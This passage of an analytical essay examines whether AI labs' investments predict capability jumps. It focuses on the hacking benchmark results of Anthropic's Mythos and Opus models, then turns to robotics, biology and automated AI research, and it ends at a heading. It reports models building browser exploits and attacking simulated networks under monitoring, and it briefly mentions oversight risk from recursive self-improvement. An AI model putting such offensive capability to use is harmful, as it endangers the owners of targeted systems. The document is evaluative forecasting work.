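One of those tests is ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine behind Google Chrome. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview ran arbitrary code with 21 of them, while no other model did so with any in the same set-up. Some early comparisons had found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which Epoch attributes partly to some testers having used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

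Epoch's index mostly measures exploit development. It is less clear that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. Reports of serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations exceeded the 2025 average by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so much of the rise could reflect more searching. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

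Older models were already good at finding flaws. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them serious. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos Preview's advantages in finding flaws are probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested longer attacks in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The hardest network simulation that Mythos Preview completed had 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over, and the institute estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Opus 4.6. It also solved 73 percent of expert-level capture-the-flag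 tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

These networks had no active defenders and did not penalise the model for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company. The model failed to finish a second simulation, based on industrial equipment. The stronger version that Glasswing partners received later completed that one too, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Epoch AI.

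### Three accounts of the cause

Carlini and colleagues say that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to hack, and that its hacking skill came from general improvements. Some evidence supports this account. Mythos Preview was a large step up in many domains, and Anthropic's own index of general capability also rose unusually fast. Depending on where the company placed the break in the trend, its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before. Anthropic attributed the faster improvement to advances by its human researchers but did not disclose those advances.

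*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis on a forecasting blog, estimates that Mythos Preview gained 6 to 8.6 months of general progress in the two months after Opus 4.6. That would put it 4 to 6.6 months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend. Epoch's estimate for hacking was 7 months, with a wide margin of error. On this rough comparison, the general jump could account for most of the jump in hacking, and perhaps all of it.

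This comparison is crude. The lower general estimate comes from reading values off a graph, and Anthropic's index relies heavily on internal tests, whereas Epoch's cyber index covers several labs. It also can't show that Mythos Preview had no cyber training, because Epoch's trend already includes models such as Sonnet 4.5, whose cyber skills Anthropic had deliberately improved. At most, the comparison suggests that Mythos Preview didn't need much more cyber training than its predecessors.

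The leap from 2 Firefox exploits to 181 could be a by-product of general progress in programming, because gradual improvement at each step of an exploit can sharply raise the overall success rate. If the 181 successes came from the 250 trials described in the system card, the success rate was 72 percent. Suppose that an exploit had ten independent and equally difficult steps. To raise its overall success rate from 1 to 72 percent, a model would have to raise its success rate at each step from 63 to 97 percent. That is still a big improvement, but a model that had become better at programming in general might achieve it without practising exploits.

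Millidge instead thinks that most of the improvement came from RL directly on cyberattacks, and that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive a serious amount of it. His main evidence is that scores rose unevenly, with huge gains in hacking, substantial ones in software engineering and smaller ones in most other areas. In his experience, making models larger brings broad but modest gains, while a spike in one skill usually comes from training on tasks made for it.

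Millidge also argues that hacking suits RL almost perfectly, because targets are plentiful and attacks are easy to check. Anthropic already had the infrastructure for training models to write code, and a model good at software engineering would succeed at some attacks from the start.

This evidence shows that training on cyberattacks was feasible and attractive, but not that Anthropic did it. Millidge has no inside information and says he holds his opinions lightly. The pattern of scores is also less clear than he suggests. One of the model's largest reported gains was 55 points on a mathematics olympiad, while its CyberGym score rose only 16 points, from 67 to 83 percent. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, so this doesn't refute him, but we can't infer cyber training from the size of the gains alone.

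Millidge expected other developers to match Mythos Preview's hacking ability within a year. By October, OpenAI was advertising a perfect ExploitBench score for GPT-6 Astra. We would expect competitors to catch up quickly if the skill depended on training tasks that any lab could build, but also if it followed from general progress, because OpenAI's models were making that progress too.

On a third reading, Anthropic's statement means only that Mythos Preview had no more cyber training than usual. A lab's standard mix of training tasks may well include hacking exercises. If Anthropic used that mix to train a stronger model, its staff could truthfully say that they hadn't set out to produce a leap in hacking skill, even though the model had practised hacking.

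Carlini and colleagues made the statement right after describing how well the model writes exploits, so "these capabilities" may not include finding and patching flaws. Anthropic had openly trained Sonnet 4.5 to do both, and its Cybersecurity RL team was recruiting four months before the announcement. Some of that work probably went into the company's strongest model.

Defensive training probably also teaches part of what an attacker needs. A model that reports a flaw usually has to prove it is real by crashing the program, and triggering the flaw is an early stage in building an exploit. ExploitBench measures progress toward an exploit with 16 separate capabilities, from reaching the flawed code to running code of the attacker's choice. Training a model to find flaws would give it practice in the first stages, and better general reasoning might help it complete the rest.

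Mythos Preview's hacking skill seems most likely to have come from large general gains combined with some cyber training, most of it for defense. Anthropic may also have trained the model directly on exploits, but the only evidence for this is indirect, and Anthropic's statement is most naturally read as a denial. Outsiders could settle much of the dispute if Anthropic disclosed how many hacking tasks it used to train Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6.

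### Forecasts made before April 2026

Several people expected AI models to become much better at hacking, but they based their forecasts on tests and trends. In April 2025, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projected models' Cybench scores and the length of the hacking tasks they could complete. It was part of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, and drew partly on polls of security professionals. It projected that AI would reach superhuman hacking ability in 2027.

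Other forecasters had underestimated AI's progress at hacking. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of 421 people, mostly early in their careers. Their median forecast for the best Cybench score by the end of 2025 was 62 percent, but the actual best was 82 percent. Cybench was the only one of the survey's five benchmarks on which Epoch judged the median forecast clearly wrong. Some respondents thought labs would avoid reporting high hacking scores for fear of scrutiny.

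Some respondents to the same survey used labs' priorities to forecast a different skill. They expected rapid progress on the coding test SWE-bench Verified because labs were optimising their models for it and even employing people to raise the score. The median forecast was 88 percent, but the best model reached only 80.9 percent. This overestimate shows that knowing a lab is trying to improve a skill isn't enough to predict how fast it will succeed, though one overestimate doesn't discredit the method.

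OpenAI gave the most direct warning. In *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published on December 10, it said it was planning as though each new model could reach the "High" level of its safety policy. At that level, a model can write working remote exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or substantially help with stealthy intrusions into companies and industrial sites. OpenAI was planning this way because its models' capture-the-flag scores had risen from 27 percent in August to 76 percent in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) adds that OpenAI attributed the increase particularly to models' ability to work longer on their own. That is a general skill, so OpenAI's explanation was closer to Anthropic's than to Millidge's.

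In January, the independent researcher Heelan went further in *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026). Heelan gave agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program for running JavaScript, and asked them to exploit it in six scenarios with different defences and goals. The agents produced more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 solved all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 solved four. GPT-5.2 solved the hardest in just over three hours, with about $50 of computation, by chaining seven function calls to write a file despite protections designed to prevent it.

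Heelan concluded that an organisation's ability to develop exploits would soon depend on how much computation it could buy rather than how many hackers it employed. One reason was that exploits are easy to check. In his tests, he set up a listener that the JavaScript program could contact only if the attack succeeded. QuickJS, the JavaScript engine he tested, is at least ten times simpler than the engines in Chrome and Firefox, so he didn't claim that models could already attack those. He urged labs to test their models on Firefox and the Linux kernel. Within three months, Anthropic reported successful exploits of both.

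On March 6, Ben Asher and colleagues also predicted the jump, writing that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, but that the gap was unlikely to last very long. Their forecast was not independent, because Anthropic's staff had been using an early version of Mythos Preview since February 24, and Carlini worked on both this report and the April one. An outsider could still have learned from the forecast and had a month to prepare.

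None of these forecasters cited Anthropic's hiring or its spending on training tasks. In *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, a writer who had recently published a piece on the future pace of AI admitted having "completely failed to anticipate" the jump. Someone may have privately drawn the right conclusion from the job posting, but the public warnings came from people who had tested models or studied their scores.

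### What the signals were worth

The table shows how much notice each warning gave. It counts to both the start of internal use and the public announcement.

| Warning | What it pointed to | Days before internal use | Days before announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's October post | Finding and fixing flaws | 144 | 186 |
| OpenAI's December warning | Working exploits, from any new OpenAI model | 76 | 118 |
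| Cybersecurity RL posting | Defensive cybersecurity | About 70 | About 115 |
| Heelan's experiment | Exploit development | 37 | 79 |
| Ben Asher and colleagues' report | Exploit development | None; 10 days after | 32 |

Anthropic's October post pointed to cybersecurity about six months before Mythos Preview was announced, but less than five months before staff began using the model. A copy of the job posting shows that it was public by mid-December, less than four months before the announcement, though it may have appeared earlier. Whoever took the job probably had little influence on the model, which was already in use in February. The posting was informative mainly because it revealed that the team existed.

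A forecaster who believed Anthropic's descriptions would have correctly expected Claude to improve at cybersecurity but misjudged which skill would improve most. Both the October post and the posting suggested that Claude would improve most at finding and fixing flaws, yet the clearest jump was in exploiting them. The post named advanced exploitation as something the team had avoided. A more sceptical reader might have correctly expected the defensive skills to carry over to attacks, since OpenAI noted in December that attackers and defenders often rely on the same knowledge and techniques. That prediction would have rested on this general fact about hacking, not on anything in the posting.

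The two signals suggested which lab to watch, and Anthropic's model turned out to be ahead of OpenAI's, but neither signal indicated how large the jump would be or when it would come. Otherwise, published test scores were more useful to a forecaster. The October post itself included a steep rise in Cybench scores. Another trend measured exploitation specifically. Anthropic found in 2025 that the simulated money its models could steal by exploiting smart contracts, which are programs that manage funds on a blockchain, was doubling every 1.1 months.

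The signals could have given some warning even if Anthropic is right about the cause. The company assigned researchers to cybersecurity partly because its models had started to be useful there. If labs tend to invest in a skill once they see it improving, investment can predict further progress without being the main reason for it. The cause matters more when there are no such signs, because if general gains were enough to produce Mythos Preview's skill, a lab that advertised no cyber jobs might have built a similar model.

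These clues are easy to overrate now that we know which posting to look for. Anthropic has also advertised training jobs in coding, office work and biology, so a forecaster reading its careers page in December would have had to decide which kind of training, if any, would lead to a dangerous jump. Nine months later, the company was still recruiting for similar work. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Cybersecurity RL (Reinforcement Learning)* (2026), posted on September 7, advertised a job in Zürich advancing its models' skills in defensive cybersecurity, now within its Security team. Much of the description matches the one from December, and it doesn't indicate whether another jump is four months away or the job simply continues work that Anthropic began in 2025.

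## How much capability arrives without targeted training?

Anthropic's later models offer a better test than Mythos Preview of how far general progress alone can improve a model's hacking. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic intentionally avoided training both Opus 5 and its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on cyber tasks. It released Opus 4.8 on May 28, 2026, and Opus 5 on July 24. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, any improvement in hacking between the two models came from other kinds of training. Claude Mythos 5, which went to selected partners on June 9, shows how much further Anthropic's strongest line of models had advanced by then.

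This comparison is the closest thing to an experiment that outsiders have, but it is loosely controlled. Anthropic changed other things between the models, and the nearly identical training sections of the three system cards don't describe those changes.

### Why Anthropic held back

On April 16, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Opus 4.7. It wrote that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, meaning it tried to make the model worse at hacking while leaving its other skills alone. In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, Bathgate could not remember another developer doing this to a frontier model.

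The attempt may have had some effect. Opus 4.7 reproduced 73.1 percent of the known vulnerabilities in CyberGym, slightly below Anthropic's updated score of 73.8 percent for Opus 4.6, even though Opus 4.7 was better at software engineering. But one test can't show how well the attempt worked, because the score might not have risen without it either.

The reported reasons for holding back mostly concern safeguards. Anthropic wanted to keep Mythos Preview's release limited and try new cyber safeguards on less capable models first. When it released Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic repeated that models at Mythos's level needed stronger safeguards before general release. Bathgate noted that training a model to refuse is never a guaranteed defence, because attackers can find ways around refusals. Attackers who do so gain less if the model lacks the skill they want to use.

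There was a commercial benefit too, because Anthropic expected the cyber filters on Opus 5 to interrupt users about 85 percent less often than those on Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5. Politics may also have played a part. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because the Trump administration was concerned about foreign nationals using them, though the restrictions were later lifted. Opus 5 was probably well into training by then, in which case this can't have been the original reason.

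Deciding not to train a skill is also an investment choice, but it is even harder to observe than deciding to train one. No job posting or purchase reveals it, and the cyber section of Opus 4.8's system card does not mention it.

### How far Opus 5 got

Anthropic reports several hacking tests in the Opus 5 system card, all with safeguards switched off. They measure different stages of an attack.

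In the OSS-Fuzz test, the model gets about 830 entry points into 228 fully patched open-source projects, with no hints. It has to find a flaw and exploit it as far as it can on the five-step scale, which ends in control of the program. The Firefox test starts from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found, in 50 categories, and the model has five attempts at each category. It earns half credit for controlling a register, one of the small storage slots a processor works from, and full credit for an exploit that copies a secret file.

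ExploitBench, the test based on Chrome's JavaScript engine, awards up to 16 flags for progress towards an exploit. CyScenarioBench, from the security company Irregular, tests whether a model can plan and carry out an attack with many dependent stages, against simulated employees and monitoring that responds. Anthropic ran nine of CyScenarioBench's challenges.

The last column of the table shows how much of the distance from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 Opus 5 covered.

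| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 99% |
| ExploitBench: average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| Firefox: register control or better | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits in 410 attempts | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Firefox: working exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
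| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz: control of the program | 0 targets | 4 targets | 13 targets | 31% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws, but trailed it by more on tests that came closer to a finished attack. Its average on ExploitBench was slightly above the 9.90 that Mythos Preview had scored. Within three and a half months, a model with no declared cyber training had matched, on that test, the model that Anthropic considered too good at hacking to release.

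The bottom row shows counts of targets, not percentages. Four and 13 successes are about 0.5 and 1.6 percent of the 830 entry points. With numbers this small, chance could explain much of the difference. If the two models were equally capable and their successes independent, a split at least as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about 5 percent of the time. The Firefox result is much firmer evidence that Mythos 5 was better at exploitation, since it produced 221 working exploits in 250 attempts and the other model produced 131 in the same number.

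Anthropic's reports give conflicting figures for Opus 4.8's success rate at finding flaws (top row). The Mythos 5 system card, published in June, gives it as 61.5 percent. But the Opus 4.8 card gives 61.5 percent as the share of targets on which the model failed, which implies a success rate of 38.5 percent, the figure repeated in July. The June figure looks like a mistake. It makes little difference to the conclusion, because Opus 5 closed nearly all of the gap to Mythos 5 from either starting point.

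The UK's AI Security Institute found an even smaller gap when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. Opus 5 completed all 32 steps of an attack on a company network in 8 of 10 attempts, compared with 6 of 10 for Mythos 5. On a newer network with antivirus software and other basic defences, Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the two Mythos models. The institute judged all three similarly capable of attacking small, weakly protected companies once inside the network.

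These networks contain planted weaknesses such as outdated software and reused passwords. An attacker has to find them and link them together, which takes persistence and good planning but not necessarily a new browser exploit. Getting better at working independently in general would help a great deal with this kind of attack and less with writing a new browser exploit. The CyScenarioBench results fit this explanation badly, because the benchmark also rewards planning and Opus 5 did much worse on it than Mythos 5. But nine challenges are too few to settle the matter.

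### What a watcher of cyber investment would have missed

The success rate for working Firefox exploits rose by about 44 percentage points between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, even though Anthropic had kept cyber tasks out of both models' training. Someone who forecast hacking skill only from investment in hacking would have expected little change, and inside knowledge of this exclusion would have made them more confident in that wrong forecast.

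Published test results gave a better clue. The partial scores in the Firefox test show how often each model got as far as register control. Dividing the number of working exploits by that count shows how often the model went on to produce a working exploit. The figures below come from the system cards for Opus 4.8, Mythos 5 and Opus 5.

| Model | Register control or better | Working exploit | Share finished |
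|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 35.2% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 68.8% | 8.8% | 13% |
| Mythos Preview | 86.8% | 70.8% | 82% |
| Opus 5 | 87.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.0% | 88.4% | 98% |

On May 28, the Opus 4.8 card showed that the model got most of the way in two out of three attempts, and that Mythos Preview usually finished from there. Readers could reasonably expect the next Opus model to start finishing too. The headline figure of 8.8 percent did not show how close Opus 4.8 was, just as counting only perfect answers can miss steady progress in arithmetic.

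The size of the jump was harder to foresee. In the April version of this test, nearly all of Mythos Preview's successes used the same two bugs. If Opus 5 also relied on a few bugs, learning one more technique could have turned dozens of near misses into successes at once.

Investment in coding would have been another clue. Anthropic lists agentic coding among the areas where Opus 5 improved most, and reports that the model more than doubled Opus 4.8's score on Frontier-Bench, which the company uses to test coding. Anthropic recruits openly for coding work, so a forecaster who treated coding investment as a sign of hacking skill would have been right to expect that skill to improve. But Anthropic always invests in coding, so the investment would not have pointed to July in particular.

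### The remaining 36 points

Mythos 5 produced working Firefox exploits 36 percentage points more often than Opus 5. It is hard to know what caused this second step, so the split between the first step's 44 points and these 36 may not separate the effect of general progress from that of targeted training. Percentages can distort such comparisons near 0 and 100, but the split looks similar on a logistic scale like the one behind Epoch AI's index, where the two steps measure 2.4 and 1.9 units.

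Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, attributes the model's weakness in cyber offence partly to Anthropic avoiding relevant training. The results give this some support. Opus 5 matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws and is close to it or ahead on many general tests, so we would expect it to be close at exploitation too. It falls short in that one skill, as it would if Mythos 5 had practised writing exploits and Opus 5 had not.

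However, Anthropic does not say in the card's training summary or its introduction to the cyber results whether Mythos 5 had any cyber training. The company was recruiting for a Cybersecurity RL team whose work would go into production models. If that work did not go into Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, the Mythos line is the obvious place for it, though this is an inference from what we know about the other models. Job postings are also limited as a signal because even a clear one doesn't show which of a lab's models will get the training.

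Mythos 5 is also probably the larger model. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, though price is an imperfect guide to size. Larger models may be better at finishing difficult work. The pattern is similar in biology, where Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 on the short tests but not on the long protein-design project, and Anthropic has not attributed that gap to withheld training.

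The estimate also depends on whether Mythos Preview had cyber training. If its developers are right that they did not explicitly train it to hack, a model could reach 70.8 percent in the Firefox test without such training. Targeted training could then explain at most the last 18 points, up to Mythos 5's 88.4 percent. But if Mythos Preview did have cyber training, targeted training could account for most of the 36 points.

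The effect of targeted training could also be larger than the 36-point gap. Opus 5 beat every other model on Frontier-Bench, so its coding skill may have helped it write exploits and partly offset its lack of targeted training. If Mythos 5 had matched that skill, its lead might have been larger. I think targeted training explains some of the gap, but nobody outside Anthropic can measure how much.

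### How clean the comparison is

The 44 points are easier to interpret than the 36, but interpreting them also depends on Anthropic's description of its training. The AI Security Institute tested what Opus 5 could do, and those tests can't show how the model learned to do it. Anthropic also benefits from the claim, since a model without cyber training is easier to present as safe for general release.

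Anthropic's wording makes it unclear what the company excluded from training. In the announcement, it wrote that it had intentionally avoided cyber tasks, but in the system card it wrote only that it "did not deliberately train" the model on them. If the first statement is exact, someone presumably checked the training tasks and removed the ones about hacking. The second would be true even if a large purchase of coding tasks had included some security exercises that nobody noticed. SecurityWeek describes the excluded material more narrowly, as offensive cyber tasks, which would still allow training in defence.

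Ordinary coding tasks can also exercise security skills. A lab would classify fixing a program that crashes on a malformed image as software engineering, even if the model first has to trace the crash to a memory error, as an attacker would. This overlap could explain why Opus 5 came closest to Mythos 5 at finding flaws. Everyday programming includes fewer tasks that resemble writing an exploit.

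All three cards also list synthetic data from other models among the training material, but don't identify those models. If Anthropic used a Mythos model to write solutions to coding problems, and that model had been trained on hacking tasks, Opus 5 could have learned some of that model's methods even if its own training included no cyber tasks. Part of Opus 5's skill would then come from cyber investment in a different model.

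Some of the capability may also come from public text. Opus 5's knowledge runs to May 2026, and by then Anthropic had published accounts of how its models attacked Firefox and other software. The card's description of the Firefox test does not mention checking whether the model had read about the bugs. Such reading is less likely to explain the OSS-Fuzz result, because that test requires the model to find flaws in fully patched programs.

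Anthropic had earlier tried to weaken Opus 4.7. If Opus 4.8 inherited some of that weakness and Opus 5 did not, part of the jump would be a recovery of suppressed skill. Opus 4.8 did better than Opus 4.7 in the Firefox test, but on OSS-Fuzz it never got past the third step of the scale, while Opus 4.7 reached the fourth on three targets.

Most of these problems would make general progress look more powerful than it is. It would look less powerful only if Anthropic was still suppressing hacking skill in Opus 5, and there is no sign of that. Even so, it would take a large hidden contribution to explain away a rise from 22 working exploits to 131, and from 2 to 99 on a separate test. I think the comparison is fairly good evidence that a lab that trains hard on coding and independent work can get a large gain in hacking within months without aiming for one.

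Evidence from a second lab supports the same conclusion. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in the AI Security Institute's tests. The institute thinks cyberattack skill is increasingly a by-product of general improvements in autonomy and programming. But its tests don't show how OpenAI trained the model, so the institute's view is an expert interpretation of a pattern rather than a finding about the cause.

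By September, Anthropic had reported that Opus 5.5 equalled or beat Mythos 5.1, an updated Mythos model, on every cyber test in the Opus 5.5 system card. If the company was still withholding cyber tasks from Opus's training, general progress had closed the gap between the two lines in two months. If it had started training Opus on those tasks, the result would show how quickly targeted training works. The card's summary of the cyber tests, unlike the one for Opus 5, has no statement about training.

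### A robot dog

Robotics is a second example of a skill that a lab says it did not aim for. In August 2025 Anthropic divided eight of its researchers, none of them roboticists, into two teams and asked them to program a four-legged robot to fetch a beach ball. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) reports that the team with access to Claude finished its tasks in about half the time the other team took. The company had first checked whether Opus 4.1, its best model at the time, could do the work alone, but the model got stuck on connecting to the robot.

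In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the exercise with Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and each move to a new task. The model did the rest, in three separate trials. The trials left out two parts of the original exercise: using a physical controller, which the model couldn't hold, and timing a person steering the robot with the model's program.

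| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four tasks that both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 minutes 35 seconds |
| All five timed tasks | Not finished | 264 minutes | 12 minutes 7 seconds |
| Lines of code | 1,136 | 10,309 | 1,045 |

Opus 4.7 connected to the camera and the lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It also wrote a working program to recognise the ball, though with an outdated method. It failed at the final goal of bringing the ball back. The robot got behind the ball and knocked it towards the start, but the model's program could not correct the robot's course finely enough. The human teams had not managed to program this either, though a researcher with more robotics experience had.

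Ilie and colleagues attribute the progress to "much more general scaling" rather than a concerted effort to improve robotics. In *Import AI 466*, Clark presents the result as a sign that better general models may make better robots possible. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so his reading isn't independent confirmation.

The robot experiment is weaker evidence than the hacking results. It had only three trials on one robot, and the tasks that went well were mostly programming: reading documentation, connecting to devices and processing images. Anthropic trains its models heavily on such work. The experiment did not involve designing the low-level control that makes a robot move, and the model failed at the one task that depended on continuous physical correction. The model's apparent robotics ability may therefore come largely from investment in coding.

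Someone watching Anthropic's careers page for robotics jobs would have missed the change from a model that could not connect to the robot to one that completed five tasks in 12 minutes. As with hacking, a test of partial progress would have been more useful. The 2025 experiment had already shown that Claude could roughly halve the time people needed. Ilie and colleagues see a recurring sequence in which models first help people, then people help models, and finally models work mostly alone.

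Clark's newsletter also describes Sunday, a household-robot start-up that does train for robotics. Sunday first trains a large general model and then improves it with a small amount of data from its own robots. It reports that its robots folded clothes successfully 99.1 percent of the time. It also says that what the model learns from the small dataset carries over more widely to new homes when the general model is stronger. If hacking works the same way, a lab with a strong general model might need only a little targeted training to go from succeeding often to succeeding almost every time, and outsiders could easily overlook such a small programme.

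## Do the signals work for biology and automated AI research?

Hacking is unusually convenient for a lab to teach a model, because the training material is free and a program can grade the model's work. Anthropic's safety policy also sets thresholds for biological weapons and automated AI research, which are hard for outsiders to track for different reasons. Labs' biology work is fairly easy to see, but nearly all of it is for medicine. Labs announce that they want to automate AI research, but they can train that capability using their own staff and code.

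### Investment in biology

According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI and Anthropic had both partnered with drug companies by January 2026 but were working on different parts of drug development. OpenAI concentrated on early discovery. It demonstrated GPT-5 working in a closed loop, in which the model proposed a change to a laboratory protocol, received the results and revised its proposal without a person in between. OpenAI had to set up basic robots to run the experiments.

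Anthropic's product, Claude for Life Sciences, was less ambitious. It connects the model to services that scientists already use, including Benchling's laboratory software, tools from the genetics company 10x Genomics, and PubMed, a database of medical papers. Kourabi and Patel described its purpose as getting drugs through documentation and approval faster. They thought both companies would probably eventually work on the whole process.

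Anthropic seems to have moved towards research since then. Its Life Sciences job posting of June 2, 2026 listed work on RL environments as well as products, and the protein-design project in its July system card tested scientific work, not paperwork. The more recent GDPx benchmark includes biology, so the data suppliers that helped build it presumably see a market for biology tasks.

AI labs may also need a new kind of supplier. Expert-data firms such as Mercor can recruit biologists but have no laboratories to produce experimental data. Kourabi and Patel expect companies like Medra to supply this data. Medra plans to build a laboratory with hundreds of robots and wants to sell the data to AI developers, without building models or designing drugs itself. A large order from an AI lab to such a company would be a clearer sign of targeted training in biology than another partnership with a drug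 company.

### Why biology spending is a poor guide to weapons risk

None of these investments has an obvious connection to weapons. A lab that wants to sell to drug companies needs biologists, protocols and protein data whether or not its models are becoming dangerous. Someone who treated every life-science product as a warning would have flagged both OpenAI and Anthropic by January without learning which was closer to a threshold.

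Anthropic's lower threshold (CB-1) concerns help with known weapons, which would consist largely of explaining published science and working out why a procedure had failed. A model could learn to do this from pretraining and general practice at reasoning, without a biology programme. In the cross-domain experiments by Cheng and colleagues, models got better at science questions even when they trained on other subjects. Written questions are much easier than laboratory work, but the result is a reason not to be reassured when a lab isn't hiring biologists.

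The higher threshold (CB-2) covers novel weapons, for which published knowledge is less likely to be enough because the model would have to contribute to original research. OpenAI's closed loop is therefore more relevant to CB-2 than Anthropic's documentation tools, though both would count equally in a simple tally of life-science projects.

Training through real experiments would be slow and expensive. Kourabi and Patel say that a biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars and that many take days. If each cost $1,000 and a lab gave its model 64 attempts at a task, as it might in coding, one task would cost $64,000. That is about 27 times what Mechanize estimates labs spend on computation for a task in ordinary RL. A thousand tasks would cost $64 million, and the lab would need buildings, robots and biological materials, so outsiders would have a good chance of noticing.

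The delay also makes learning harder. A model that works for days before it receives one score gets little information about which of its decisions mattered, and expensive chips may sit idle while it waits. Labs can reduce both problems by having a grader score individual steps. OpenAI's FrontierScience, a test of scientific research tasks, already grades open-ended work this way, with rubrics that list what a good answer should contain.

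Rubrics also allow a lab to train a model without any experiments, which would be much harder to detect. The lab could pay a few virologists to write questions and scoring rules, then run everything on its own computers. It could also use public data, as Google DeepMind did when it trained AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, on about 170,000 entries from the Protein Data Bank. But published results often disagree even on basic questions, which makes graders built from the literature less reliable. A model might learn to satisfy the rubric without becoming much better at laboratory work.

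### Where models stand on the biological thresholds

Anthropic treated Opus 5 as past CB-1 only as a precaution, and judged that even Mythos 5.2 fell short of CB-2. It therefore applied safeguards before anyone had established that a model had reached CB-1. That is sensible policy, but it leaves forecasters with no date to check their signals against. The Firefox results show roughly when Anthropic's models became good at writing exploits, but no comparable results show when, or whether, a model became able to help an undergraduate make a weapon.

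Biology also lacks an equivalent of the comparison between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The training exclusion Anthropic announced for those models covers cyber tasks, so we can't tell how much of its models' biological skill comes from general progress and how much from the life-science work. If Anthropic excluded biology tasks from the training of one line of models, and published long laboratory-style tests of that line and a line trained without the exclusion, outsiders could start to find out.

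### The public goal of automating AI research

AI research and development involves choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and interpreting the results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) use "automation" for anything from a model that suggests hypotheses to teams of artificial researchers that do the whole job. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, their paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, they warn that automation could bring other destructive capabilities sooner and make the work harder for people to oversee. In the extreme case, recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI builds a better successor with little human help.

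Labs openly say they want much of this. In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026). He called these goals the "core thrust" of the company's research programme. Kourabi and Patel report that Anthropic projects that systems like Claude will autonomously find breakthroughs in 2027 that would otherwise take years.

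Altman's statement is far more useful to a forecaster than a job posting, because he named the capability, gave a date and left no doubt that OpenAI was working towards it. OpenAI then declared on time that it had reached the intern goal, citing its own measurements in *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It also said it was making strong progress towards the 2028 goal.

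By OpenAI's own account, that gave outsiders 11 months of lead time for the first goal. The main weakness is that OpenAI set the goal, defined it and judged whether it had succeeded. Altman's sentence did not specify what an intern should be able to do, and a lab can meet almost any vague target if it chooses the definition.

Figures from November make the achievement look more modest. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They handled 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks related to inference, the process of running a finished model. An agent that fails more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks when working alone probably needs a lot of direction on one that takes days. This is consistent with OpenAI's definition,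 which allows for human direction, but few employers would be happy with an intern who needed that much.

The March 2028 goal is much harder. OpenAI acknowledged in September that it did not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely (Fortune, 2026). It also wrote that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue. Until that changes, it would be hard to call its systems "AI researchers" under any demanding definition.

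### Why the training is hard to see

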